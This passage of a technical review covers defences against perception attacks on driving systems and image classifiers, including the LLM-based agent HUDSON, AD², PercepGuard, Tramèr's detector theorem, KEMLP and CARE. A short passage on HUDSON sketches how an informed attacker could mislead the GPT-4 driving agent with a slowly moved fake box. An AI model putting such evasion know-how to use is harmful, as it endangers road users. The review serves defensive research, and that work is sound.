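Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, replaced the specially trained network with a general language model. Their system, HUDSON, describes the last few frames in ordinary English, listing each object's label, position and speed along with the weather and type of road. It then prompts the model to look for objects that don't suit the location, movements that don't fit an object's speed, and labels that suddenly change or disappear. The model then makes a driving decision, such as maintaining speed, slowing down or changing lanes.

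All the tests ran in CARLA. Each scene had four clean frames followed by three attacked ones. Across 3,300 attacks, GPT-4 reported an inconsistency in 83% and chose a safe action in 86%, but its performance varied widely by type of attack.

| Attack | Inconsistency reported | Safe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on a sign or vehicle | 100% | 100% |
| Vehicle, sign or pedestrian hidden | 100% | 100% |
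| False vehicle added | 97% | 100% |
| False stop sign added | 90% | 13% |
| False pedestrian added | 72% | 77% |
| Vehicle's box moved into the car's path | 97% | 100% |
| Pedestrian's box moved into the car's path | 25% | 73% |
| Vehicle's box moved out of the car's path | 48% | 45% |
| Pedestrian's box moved out of the car's path | 59% | 93% |

(The safe decision rates for the four box-moving attacks average 78%, but the paper's total assumes 88%.)

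The results depended mostly on the instructions. Without them, GPT-4 made a safe decision in only 15% of the scenes tested and never reported an inconsistency.

The perfect scores at the top of the table depend on the clean frames. In 449 of the 700 miscategorisation tests, GPT-4's stated reason was a change over time, such as a stop sign turning into a speed limit sign. Song and colleagues assume that the car records some clean frames before any attack begins. But an attacker using stickers would put them on the sign before the car arrived, so the car might never record it as a stop sign. The model would then have to rely on the surroundings, as SCEME does.

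The tests also didn't include an attacker who knew about HUDSON. Song and colleagues reason that an attacker can change only the numbers and labels in the description, and can't insert instructions to the model. Even if that is true, an attacker could move a hijacked box into the next lane at the speed of a normal lane change, which would give the model little evidence of an attack.

### Comparing cameras and consecutive frames

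Some driving systems are end-to-end, meaning they go straight from sensor data to a driving plan and never produce labels or boxes to check. In *AD²* (February 2026), Sahu, Hazra and colleagues presented a detector for these systems that needs only the camera images. Its input is images from the left, centre and right cameras at two consecutive moments. One part of the network compares the three views, whose edges overlap, and another compares the two moments.

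Sahu and colleagues first attacked two driving systems in CARLA, using simulated versions of three attacks:

- sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture
- electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips
- small perturbations that make object detectors report objects that aren't there

The blur was the most damaging, reducing the driving score of one system, Transfuser, from 100 to 0.13 when it affected every frame and to 36 when it affected only one frame in eleven. The scores seem to come from a single run per setting, so small differences are unreliable. The other system, Interfuser, scored 74 without any attack and 100 under three of the interference settings.

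AD² classified all 4,450 test examples correctly. The examples came from a different route than the training images but contained the same three attacks, and the attackers did not know about the detector. CyberDet, an existing detector that AD² was meant to improve on, already got 98.1% right.

It's also doubtful that AD² relies mainly on consistency. Some test examples had a clean frame followed by an attacked one, and others had the reverse. The two frames disagree equally in both cases, but the correct answer is "attack" for the first and "benign" for the second. To get both right, the network must recognise what an attacked frame looks like. It could easily learn that for three known attacks, but what it learned might be useless against a fourth.

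### False alarms per hour

A driver or fleet operator would care more about how often the alarm goes off than about the false positive rate. The published figures for PercepGuard allow a rough estimate. The BDD100K tracking videos contain about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds each, which is roughly 18 hours of driving and 7,300 objects an hour. If PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would raise about 365 false alarms an hour, or six a minute.

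The true number could be lower, because some objects leave the frame too soon for PercepGuard to check, and a car could ignore alarms about anything outside its path. The 5% also comes from a selected set of about 5,000 objects, with a different mix of classes. But these details couldn't reduce false alarms to an average of one every ten hours. For that, PercepGuard could wrongly flag only about one object in 73,000, compared with one in 20 at the 5% rate.

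AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean examples, but its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17%, at the 95% confidence level. At 20 frames a second, that rate would produce about 120 false alarms an hour.

Errors in consecutive video frames are far from independent, because a van with an oddly shaped box has the same odd box in the next frame. Waiting for several suspicious frames before raising an alarm therefore prevents fewer false positives than it would if errors were independent. In that case, a check that was wrong on 5% of frames would be wrong three times in a row only about once in 8,000. PercepGuard's false positive rate stopped improving after four or five frames.

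Repeated frames make it harder for attackers to keep up a false label, as the road tests with the monitor showed. Relying on this is risky, though, because in the Transfuser result, blurring fewer than two frames a second was enough to cause collisions. A rule that waited for three attacked frames in a row would never have raised an alarm.

### Delay, and what the car should do next

Man and colleagues calculate that PercepGuard needs 0.17 seconds to reach a decision, the time five frames take at 30 frames a second. But their videos had five frames a second, so the tracks they tested covered about a second of movement. Five frames captured in 0.17 seconds would show much less movement, so PercepGuard might need more frames. If it needed a full second of video, a car at 60 miles an hour would travel about 27 metres before PercepGuard reached a decision.

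HUDSON is currently far too slow for driving. GPT-4 took an average of 11.8 seconds to answer. In that time, a car would travel about 140 metres at 43 kilometres an hour, the speed in one of the paper's stop sign examples. Gemma, a much smaller model, took 2.4 seconds but chose a safe action less often, in 80% of cases. The tests scored each decision as if it had arrived at once, so HUDSON's safety figures don't reflect the delay. By contrast, AD² takes well under a millisecond, and VOGUES ran at 23 frames a second on a laptop.

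Once a detector flags a possible attack, the car has to respond. UnMask could replace a suspicious label with a better one, but a wrong replacement on a motorway could be as dangerous as the attack. PercepGuard and VOGUES raise an alarm and leave the response to the rest of the car's software. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that would park the car safely, but leave this for future work.

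HUDSON's tests do cover the response, and the results for false stop signs, which were meant to make the car stop, show why responding correctly is difficult. GPT-4 flagged something odd about 90% of the signs but avoided an unnecessary stop in only 13% of cases. In one example, it flagged the sign's sudden appearance as questionable but still chose stopping as the most appropriate action. A careful human driver might do the same, since ignoring a real stop sign is usually worse than obeying a false one.

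If a driving system brakes whenever its check raises an alarm, an attacker can stop the car with a clumsy attack that sets off the alarm, without creating a convincing obstacle.

A better response would depend on the information the car had before the attack. HUDSON prompts the model to use earlier frames to predict where objects should be. When an attack hid the vehicle in front, GPT-4 treated it as still there and changed lanes. This was safe in the simulator, where the earlier frames were always clean and the system had information showing that the next lane was free.

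Another option is to drive more cautiously all the time, as Interfuser does. Its safety controller applies extra constraints before the car acts, and Sahu and colleagues credit this for its smaller losses under attack. But even without an attack, it made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of a route just over a kilometre long.

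## What has been proved about detectors

A proof can cover every possible change within a given distance, while a test with an informed attacker covers only the attacks somebody tried. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr proved that any detector robust to all changes up to distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust to all changes up to ε/2. The classifier is far too slow to use, but the result makes strong claims about detectors easier to judge.

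### Counting an alarm as a success

The theorem needs precise definitions of robustness with and without an alarm. For an ordinary classifier f, the robust risk at distance ε is the share of images for which an attacker can find any harmful change of that size:

R(f, ε) = E[max over x̂ within ε of x of 1{f(x̂) ≠ y}]

Here y is the correct label of the clean image x, and 1{…} is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the risk.

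A detector g can also reject an image. In UnMask, for example, g is the classifier and the parts check together: it gives the classifier's label unless the check raises an alarm. Its robust risk is

R(g, ε) = E[max over x̂ within ε of x of 1{g(x) ≠ y, or g(x̂) is neither y nor "reject"}]

The detector g succeeds on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version. Without the condition on the clean version, a detector that rejected everything would succeed on every image.

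Both definitions use the worst change for each image, so a detector that stops 99 out of 100 attempts on a photograph still fails on that photograph if the hundredth gets through. Carlini's attack on AmI got through by retrying.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Given a detector g, the new classifier handles an image x̂ as follows:

- It runs g on x̂. If g accepts the image, the classifier uses g's label.
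- If g rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and uses that image's label.
- If there is no such image, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose g is robust up to ε on a clean image x, and an attacker changes x to an image x̂ at most ε/2 away.

If g accepts x̂, its label must be correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.

If g rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

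d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Since g accepts x′ and is robust up to ε, its label for x′ must also be correct. The new classifier is therefore correct on every image where g was robust, and it is at least as accurate as g on clean images.

With a budget of 8 intensity levels, for instance, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 4 and the search may change it by up to another 4, so the total stays within the 8 levels that the detector can handle.

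The search makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 colour values. Changing each by up to 4 levels in either direction gives nine options per value, so there are 9 to the power of 3,072 possible images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A more efficient search might find an accepted image quickly, but there is no general guarantee of this for a neural network.

### The link to error-correcting codes

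The same argument appears in coding theory. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", and noise may flip some digits. The two codewords differ in three places, so a receiver who only checks for errors can detect up to two flips. A receiver who wants to recover the message can pick the nearest codeword, but this works for only one flip, because two flips could turn 000 into 110, which is closer to 111.

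In Tramèr's version, clean images are the codewords and the attacker's perturbation is the noise. If errors up to some size can be detected, codewords with different meanings are at least that far apart, so errors of half that size can be corrected. Because nobody has a list of all clean images, the classifier uses the detector to determine which nearby images are acceptable.

Conversely, given a classifier f that is robust up to ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector searches the images within ε/2 of its input and rejects the input if f labels any of them differently from the input.

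Suppose f is robust on x, and an attacker produces an x̂ within ε of x that the detector accepts. The image halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. f must give this image the correct label, because f is robust around x, and the same label as x̂, because the detector found no disagreement around x̂. So the label of x̂ is correct.

This direction lowers accuracy on clean images to the robust accuracy of the original classifier f. The detector can't distinguish an attacked image from a clean one near a class boundary, so it rejects both. If f correctly labels 95% of clean images but is robust on only 79%, the detector rejects or mislabels 21% of clean images.

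The two results mean that an alarm can at best double the distance a system withstands, if computing time is ignored. Some systems with proven guarantees show the same pattern. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A separately developed certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255.

Limits on classifiers carry over too. For some artificial tasks, researchers have proved that an accurate classifier can't be robust at a certain distance ε. It follows that an accurate detector can't be robust at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 for this case, but its theorem gives 2ε.)

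### Checking published claims

Tramèr describes two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. One is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at an L∞ distance of 4/255. The other is a detector with the same claimed accuracy at 8/255. If computing time is ignored, the second claim implies the first. Experts would have doubted the classifier claim when Tramèr's paper appeared in 2022, because the best figure at that distance was then about 79% for classifiers trained without extra data. The detector claim sounds more believable because people tend to think of detection as the easier task.

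If a very slow classifier could be much more robust than the ones people can run, the detector would imply nothing remarkable. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether one could, but argues that robustness is more likely to be limited by data than by computing. Adversarial training reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but makes errors on new ones. The construction uses no more training data than the detector did, and needs extra computing only when it labels an image.

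He then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors, none of which was a semantic consistency check such as UnMask, SCEME or AmI. The most similar is feature squeezing, which doesn't use the meaning of the label. These are five of the results.

| Detector and dataset | Distance | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
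| *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues, ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The paper describes all 12 as far better, which is too strong, because three were better by two, four and seven points. The other nine were better by 11 to 74 points.

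The 74-point gap comes from a detector tested on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often turn a 3 into a real 8, which no detector could be expected to flag.

Most of the 14 papers did not report worst-case robustness, so Tramèr estimated it from their error rates:

robust risk ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + the classifier's own error rate

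This treats the attacks in each paper as the worst possible ones, a claim some of the researchers may not have intended. The result is still a useful warning against taking a high detection rate as evidence that a detector will withstand attacks in general.

### What follows for consistency checks

The same estimate is possible for UnMask. In its main test, UnMask had a false positive rate of 9.66% and missed 3.25% of attacks, and the classifier alone misclassified 2% or 3% of clean images. That leaves a robust accuracy of about 84% at an L2 budget of 300, which would imply that a classifier exists with the same robust accuracy at a budget of 150.

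It is hard to say whether this would be a breakthrough, because the test used three classes that Freitas and colleagues chose themselves, and nobody has spent years building and attacking classifiers for those classes. Robustness is easier to achieve when there are few classes and they look very different.

More importantly, the 3.25% comes from attackers who ignored the check. The theorem concerns the worst change within the budget, which can't be determined from an average over attacks aimed at another network. UnMask's results therefore neither contradict the theorem nor meet its conditions. The same is true of the scene checks tested against attackers who were unaware of them. Many of those studies also report only a ROC-AUC, which doesn't give a useful bound on the robust risk.

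ADC's results against SCEME are much closer to the worst case. Informed attackers succeeded in 80% of miscategorisation attempts on VOC. Even before counting false alarms, that leaves at most 20% robust accuracy, which would not surprise people who work on robust classifiers.

If a future consistency check seems to withstand informed attackers on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a reader can compare it with the most robust known classifier at half the perturbation size. If the check did much better, that would be a reason to look for a stronger attack before believing the result.

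The theorem doesn't cover the patch attacks used against X-Detect and PercepGuard. Its proof needs the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of a patch attack, the size of one connected area, does not satisfy. For example, an attacker might cover the left corner of an image with a patch, and the classifier's search might then change an area of the same size in the right corner. The total change is then two separate patches, which the detector was not built to handle.

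PercepGuard did better when it had evidence from outside the image, in this case speed data that the attacker could not alter. The proof still works if the speed reading stays fixed, but the classifier it produces also uses that reading, so a record set by image-only classifiers is no longer the right baseline.

The theorem only rules out getting much more robustness from detection than from classification with the same information, so a system could still become more robust by using more knowledge. Several research groups have tried to prove that explicit rules about objects, such as "stop signs are octagonal", can improve classification under attack.

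### Adding rules about shapes and symbols

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, describe KEMLP, a system that combines a main classifier with smaller networks for related tasks. For a stop sign, the extra networks might look for an octagon or the word "STOP". KEMLP connects them to the final answer with two kinds of rule:

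- A permissive rule goes from the evidence to the label, as in "if the sign is an octagon, it is a stop sign".
- A preventative rule goes from the label to the evidence, as in "if it is a stop sign, it must be an octagon".

Unlike UnMask's list of parts, rules about shape and content can separate a stop sign from a speed limit sign.

KEMLP doesn't treat a broken rule as proof of an error. It gives each rule a weight, learned from training data, and calculates the probability of each answer o:

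P(o) ∝ exp(b + w · 1{o = s} + Σ wᵢ · 1{sᵢ ⇒ o} + Σ wⱼ · 1{o ⇒ sⱼ})

Here s is the main classifier's answer, sᵢ and sⱼ are the answers of the extra networks, and b is a starting preference that can differ between answers. An answer gains a rule's weight unless it breaks the rule. For example, if the octagon network detects an octagon, the answer "not a stop sign" breaks the permissive rule and does not gain that rule's weight.

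The theory is about a weighted average of accuracy on clean and attacked images. It depends on how often each extra network is right and on the strong assumption that the networks make their mistakes independently, given the true label and whether the image is clean or attacked.

Gürel and colleagues work out a simple case with n permissive and n preventative networks. The main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. Each permissive network reports its evidence with probability p when the label applies and q when it doesn't, and the preventative networks have matching error rates. Accuracy is then at least

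1 − exp(−2n(p − q)²)

which approaches 100% as n grows, provided p is larger than q. Even weak networks are enough if there are plenty of them.

The exponent seems to be twice as large as it should be. The paper's more general theorem gives n instead of 2n once the main classifier cancels out, and direct calculation supports this. With 100 networks of each kind, p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the printed formula allows an error rate of at most 0.03%, but a majority vote would be wrong about 0.2% of the time. With the corrected exponent, the improvement is slower but approaches the same limit.

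Another theorem gives a condition that guarantees an improvement over the main classifier alone. In the same simple case, with p = 0.8, q = 0.2 and half the images attacked, the condition holds with at least 11 networks of each kind. Fewer would probably be enough in practice, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The experiments used 12 kinds of German road sign and measured how often the systems gave the right answer when attackers had full access to the main classifier.

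| L∞ budget | Main classifier alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% |

On stop signs with stickers, accuracy rose from 5% to 87.5%. These improvements are large, but the attackers targeted only the main classifier, so the attacks affected the extra networks only indirectly. KEMLP also did better than its baselines in a more demanding test, where attackers trained a copy of the whole system and attacked that, but none of these figures is a guarantee.

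### Several part detectors, failing separately or together

A small calculation shows how much the assumption of independent mistakes matters. Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a bicycle as a bird. A check uses several networks, each looking for a different bicycle part, and accepts the false label if more than half of them fail. Each network fails on 20% of attacks.

The table gives the share of attacks that pass the check under three assumptions. In the middle case, 5% of attacks disturb something common to all the networks, which makes every network fail at once. On the remaining attacks, the networks fail independently, at a rate that keeps each network's overall failure rate at 20%.

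| Number of part networks | Independent failures | 5% of attacks defeat all | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 7.9% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 5.3% | 20% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 20% |

If the networks fail independently, using 21 instead of one cuts the check's pass rate by a factor of about 200. If they always fail together, the other 20 don't lower the pass rate at all. In the middle case, where failures are partly correlated, no number of networks can bring the pass rate below 5%.

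A tester who measured each network separately would find the same 20% failure rate in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the tester has to record which networks fail on the same image.

Shared failures are likely because networks trained on similar photographs often have similar weaknesses, and some systems share an encoder. An informed attacker also searches for images on which the networks fail together. Such images may be rare among ordinary attacks, but the attacker needs only one. The 20% is no longer fixed either, because it described attackers who had some other target.

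The calculation for KEMLP is therefore valid for any set of attacks in which the networks fail independently, but it can't rule out an attacker producing a set in which they don't.

### Guarantees that allow for joint failure

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) avoid assuming independence. They first bound how far an attack can move each network's output, then consider every combination of outputs within those bounds.

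The first step uses randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to an image many times and averages a network's confidence over the noisy copies. A small change to the image can move this average only so far. If the average confidence is c, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the attacker may change the image by an L2 distance of r, the new confidence is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With c = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, the confidence can't fall below 0.61. With r = 0.50, the limit is only 0.24. A similar formula gives the highest possible confidence.

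The second step combines the networks through a Markov logic network, a probability model with weighted rules like KEMLP's. The model scores each combination of true and false statements about the image. The probability of a stop sign is the total score of the combinations in which the image shows a stop sign, divided by the total score of all combinations. With 25 statements, the model already has more than 33 million combinations to score.

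Yang and colleagues prove that checking the robustness of such a model exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult logic problem. They instead compute a bound by taking the worst case for the top and bottom of the fraction separately. This bound is always valid but may be pessimistic. Certifying one road sign with 25 networks took 5.39 seconds.

In an illustrative example from the paper, an attack could reduce a stop sign network's confidence to 0.3, which is too low to guarantee the right answer on its own. But the attack can't reduce the confidence of the networks for the octagon and the word "STOP" below 0.9, and the rules raise the guaranteed probability of a stop sign to 0.7.

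The effect appears with just two rules, "a stop sign is an octagon" and "a sign with the word STOP is a stop sign", each with a weight of 3. If the stop sign network's confidence is 0.3 and the octagon and STOP networks' confidences are both 0.9, the probability of a stop sign is 0.73. If an attack lowers the other two confidences to 0.3 as well, the probability falls to 0.17, which is below the stop sign network's own 0.3. The rules pass on the extra networks' outputs, including their mistakes, so a guarantee that covers joint failure requires extra networks that are robust themselves.

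With each method at its best noise level, the share of road signs with a guaranteed correct answer improved modestly.

| L2 distance | Smoothing without rules | Smoothing with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The comparison in the table is fairer than one at a fixed noise level, which can exaggerate the benefit of using rules. With σ = 0.12 and a distance of 0.50, the guarantee covers 73.2% of signs when the method uses rules and none when it doesn't, but the method without rules also reaches 73.2% with more noise.

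### CARE and the size of the guarantee

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) handles joint failure more simply. It replaces the exact rule calculation with a fast approximation by a graph neural network, then applies randomised smoothing to the whole system. Smoothing treats the system as a single function from image to final label, so it doesn't matter whether the networks inside fail separately or together.

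The guaranteed distance depends on how often the most likely class wins on noisy copies of the image. If its probability is pₐ and the runner-up's is p_b, the distance is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pₐ) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

With σ = 1, if the top class wins 98% of the time and the runner-up 2%, the guarantee holds up to an L2 distance of about 2.05.

For a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, Zhang and colleagues used networks for 85 attributes, such as "furry" or "has a tail", and 28 broader groups, such as big cats. The outputs of these networks were the inputs to 1,590 rules. The next table gives the share of test examples with a guaranteed correct answer at the distances the paper highlights.

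| Task | Distance | Best method without rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | L2, 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Five-letter words | L2, 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Road signs | L2, 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 altered features | 53.8% | 54.5% |

(For the PDF files, the paper's headline compares CARE with a method that reached 22.6%. Its own results include a stronger one at 53.8%, so almost nothing remains of the gain.)

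Rules clearly helped with the animals and the words. The words came from a list of 50, and any three correctly read letters identified a word, so errors in the other two did little harm. A single network trained on the animals' attributes as well as their names reached only 34.0%, which suggests that the extra labels alone don't explain CARE's result. Among the image tasks, the gain was smallest on road signs, even though that task is the closest to the stop sign attacks that motivated much of this research.

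Adding more knowledge raised the guaranteed share. Among the animals, at a distance of 2.0, it was 29.2% with 10 extra networks, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all of them. With 10, CARE did worse at this distance than three methods without rules, two of which reached 34.0% and one 36.0%, although according to the paper CARE beats the baselines with only 10.

The guaranteed distances are small compared with the attacks on consistency checks. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, as is usual, an L2 distance of 2.0 on a 224 × 224 photograph corresponds to changing every colour value by about 1.3 levels out of 255. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8 can change every value by 8 levels, which is an L2 distance of about 12. Stickers on a stop sign also far exceed the guaranteed distances, so KEMLP's good results on stickers are only experimental.

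Zhang and colleagues also attacked CARE. They explored attacks that involved the attributes, but their main results come from attacks on the main classifier alone. On the word task, with σ = 0.25 and a distance of 0.8, CARE was right 84.2% of the time against these attacks, while its guarantee covered 43.6%. For animals, with σ = 1 and a distance of 2.4, the figures were 73.4% and 56.0%. Accuracy against an informed attacker's best possible attack should lie between the two figures for each task, and a strong attack on the whole system could narrow the range.

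CARE can also become a detector with a guarantee, by the converse of Tramèr's theorem. The detector would reject any photograph whose label CARE could not certify up to a distance of 2.0. For 61.8% of the clean animal photographs, no change up to a distance of 4.0 could then produce a wrong label that the detector accepts. But the detector would reject or mislabel the other 38.2%, whereas CARE alone mislabels 13.0%. It would also be slow, because certification used 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph and CARE runs at least 86 networks on every copy.
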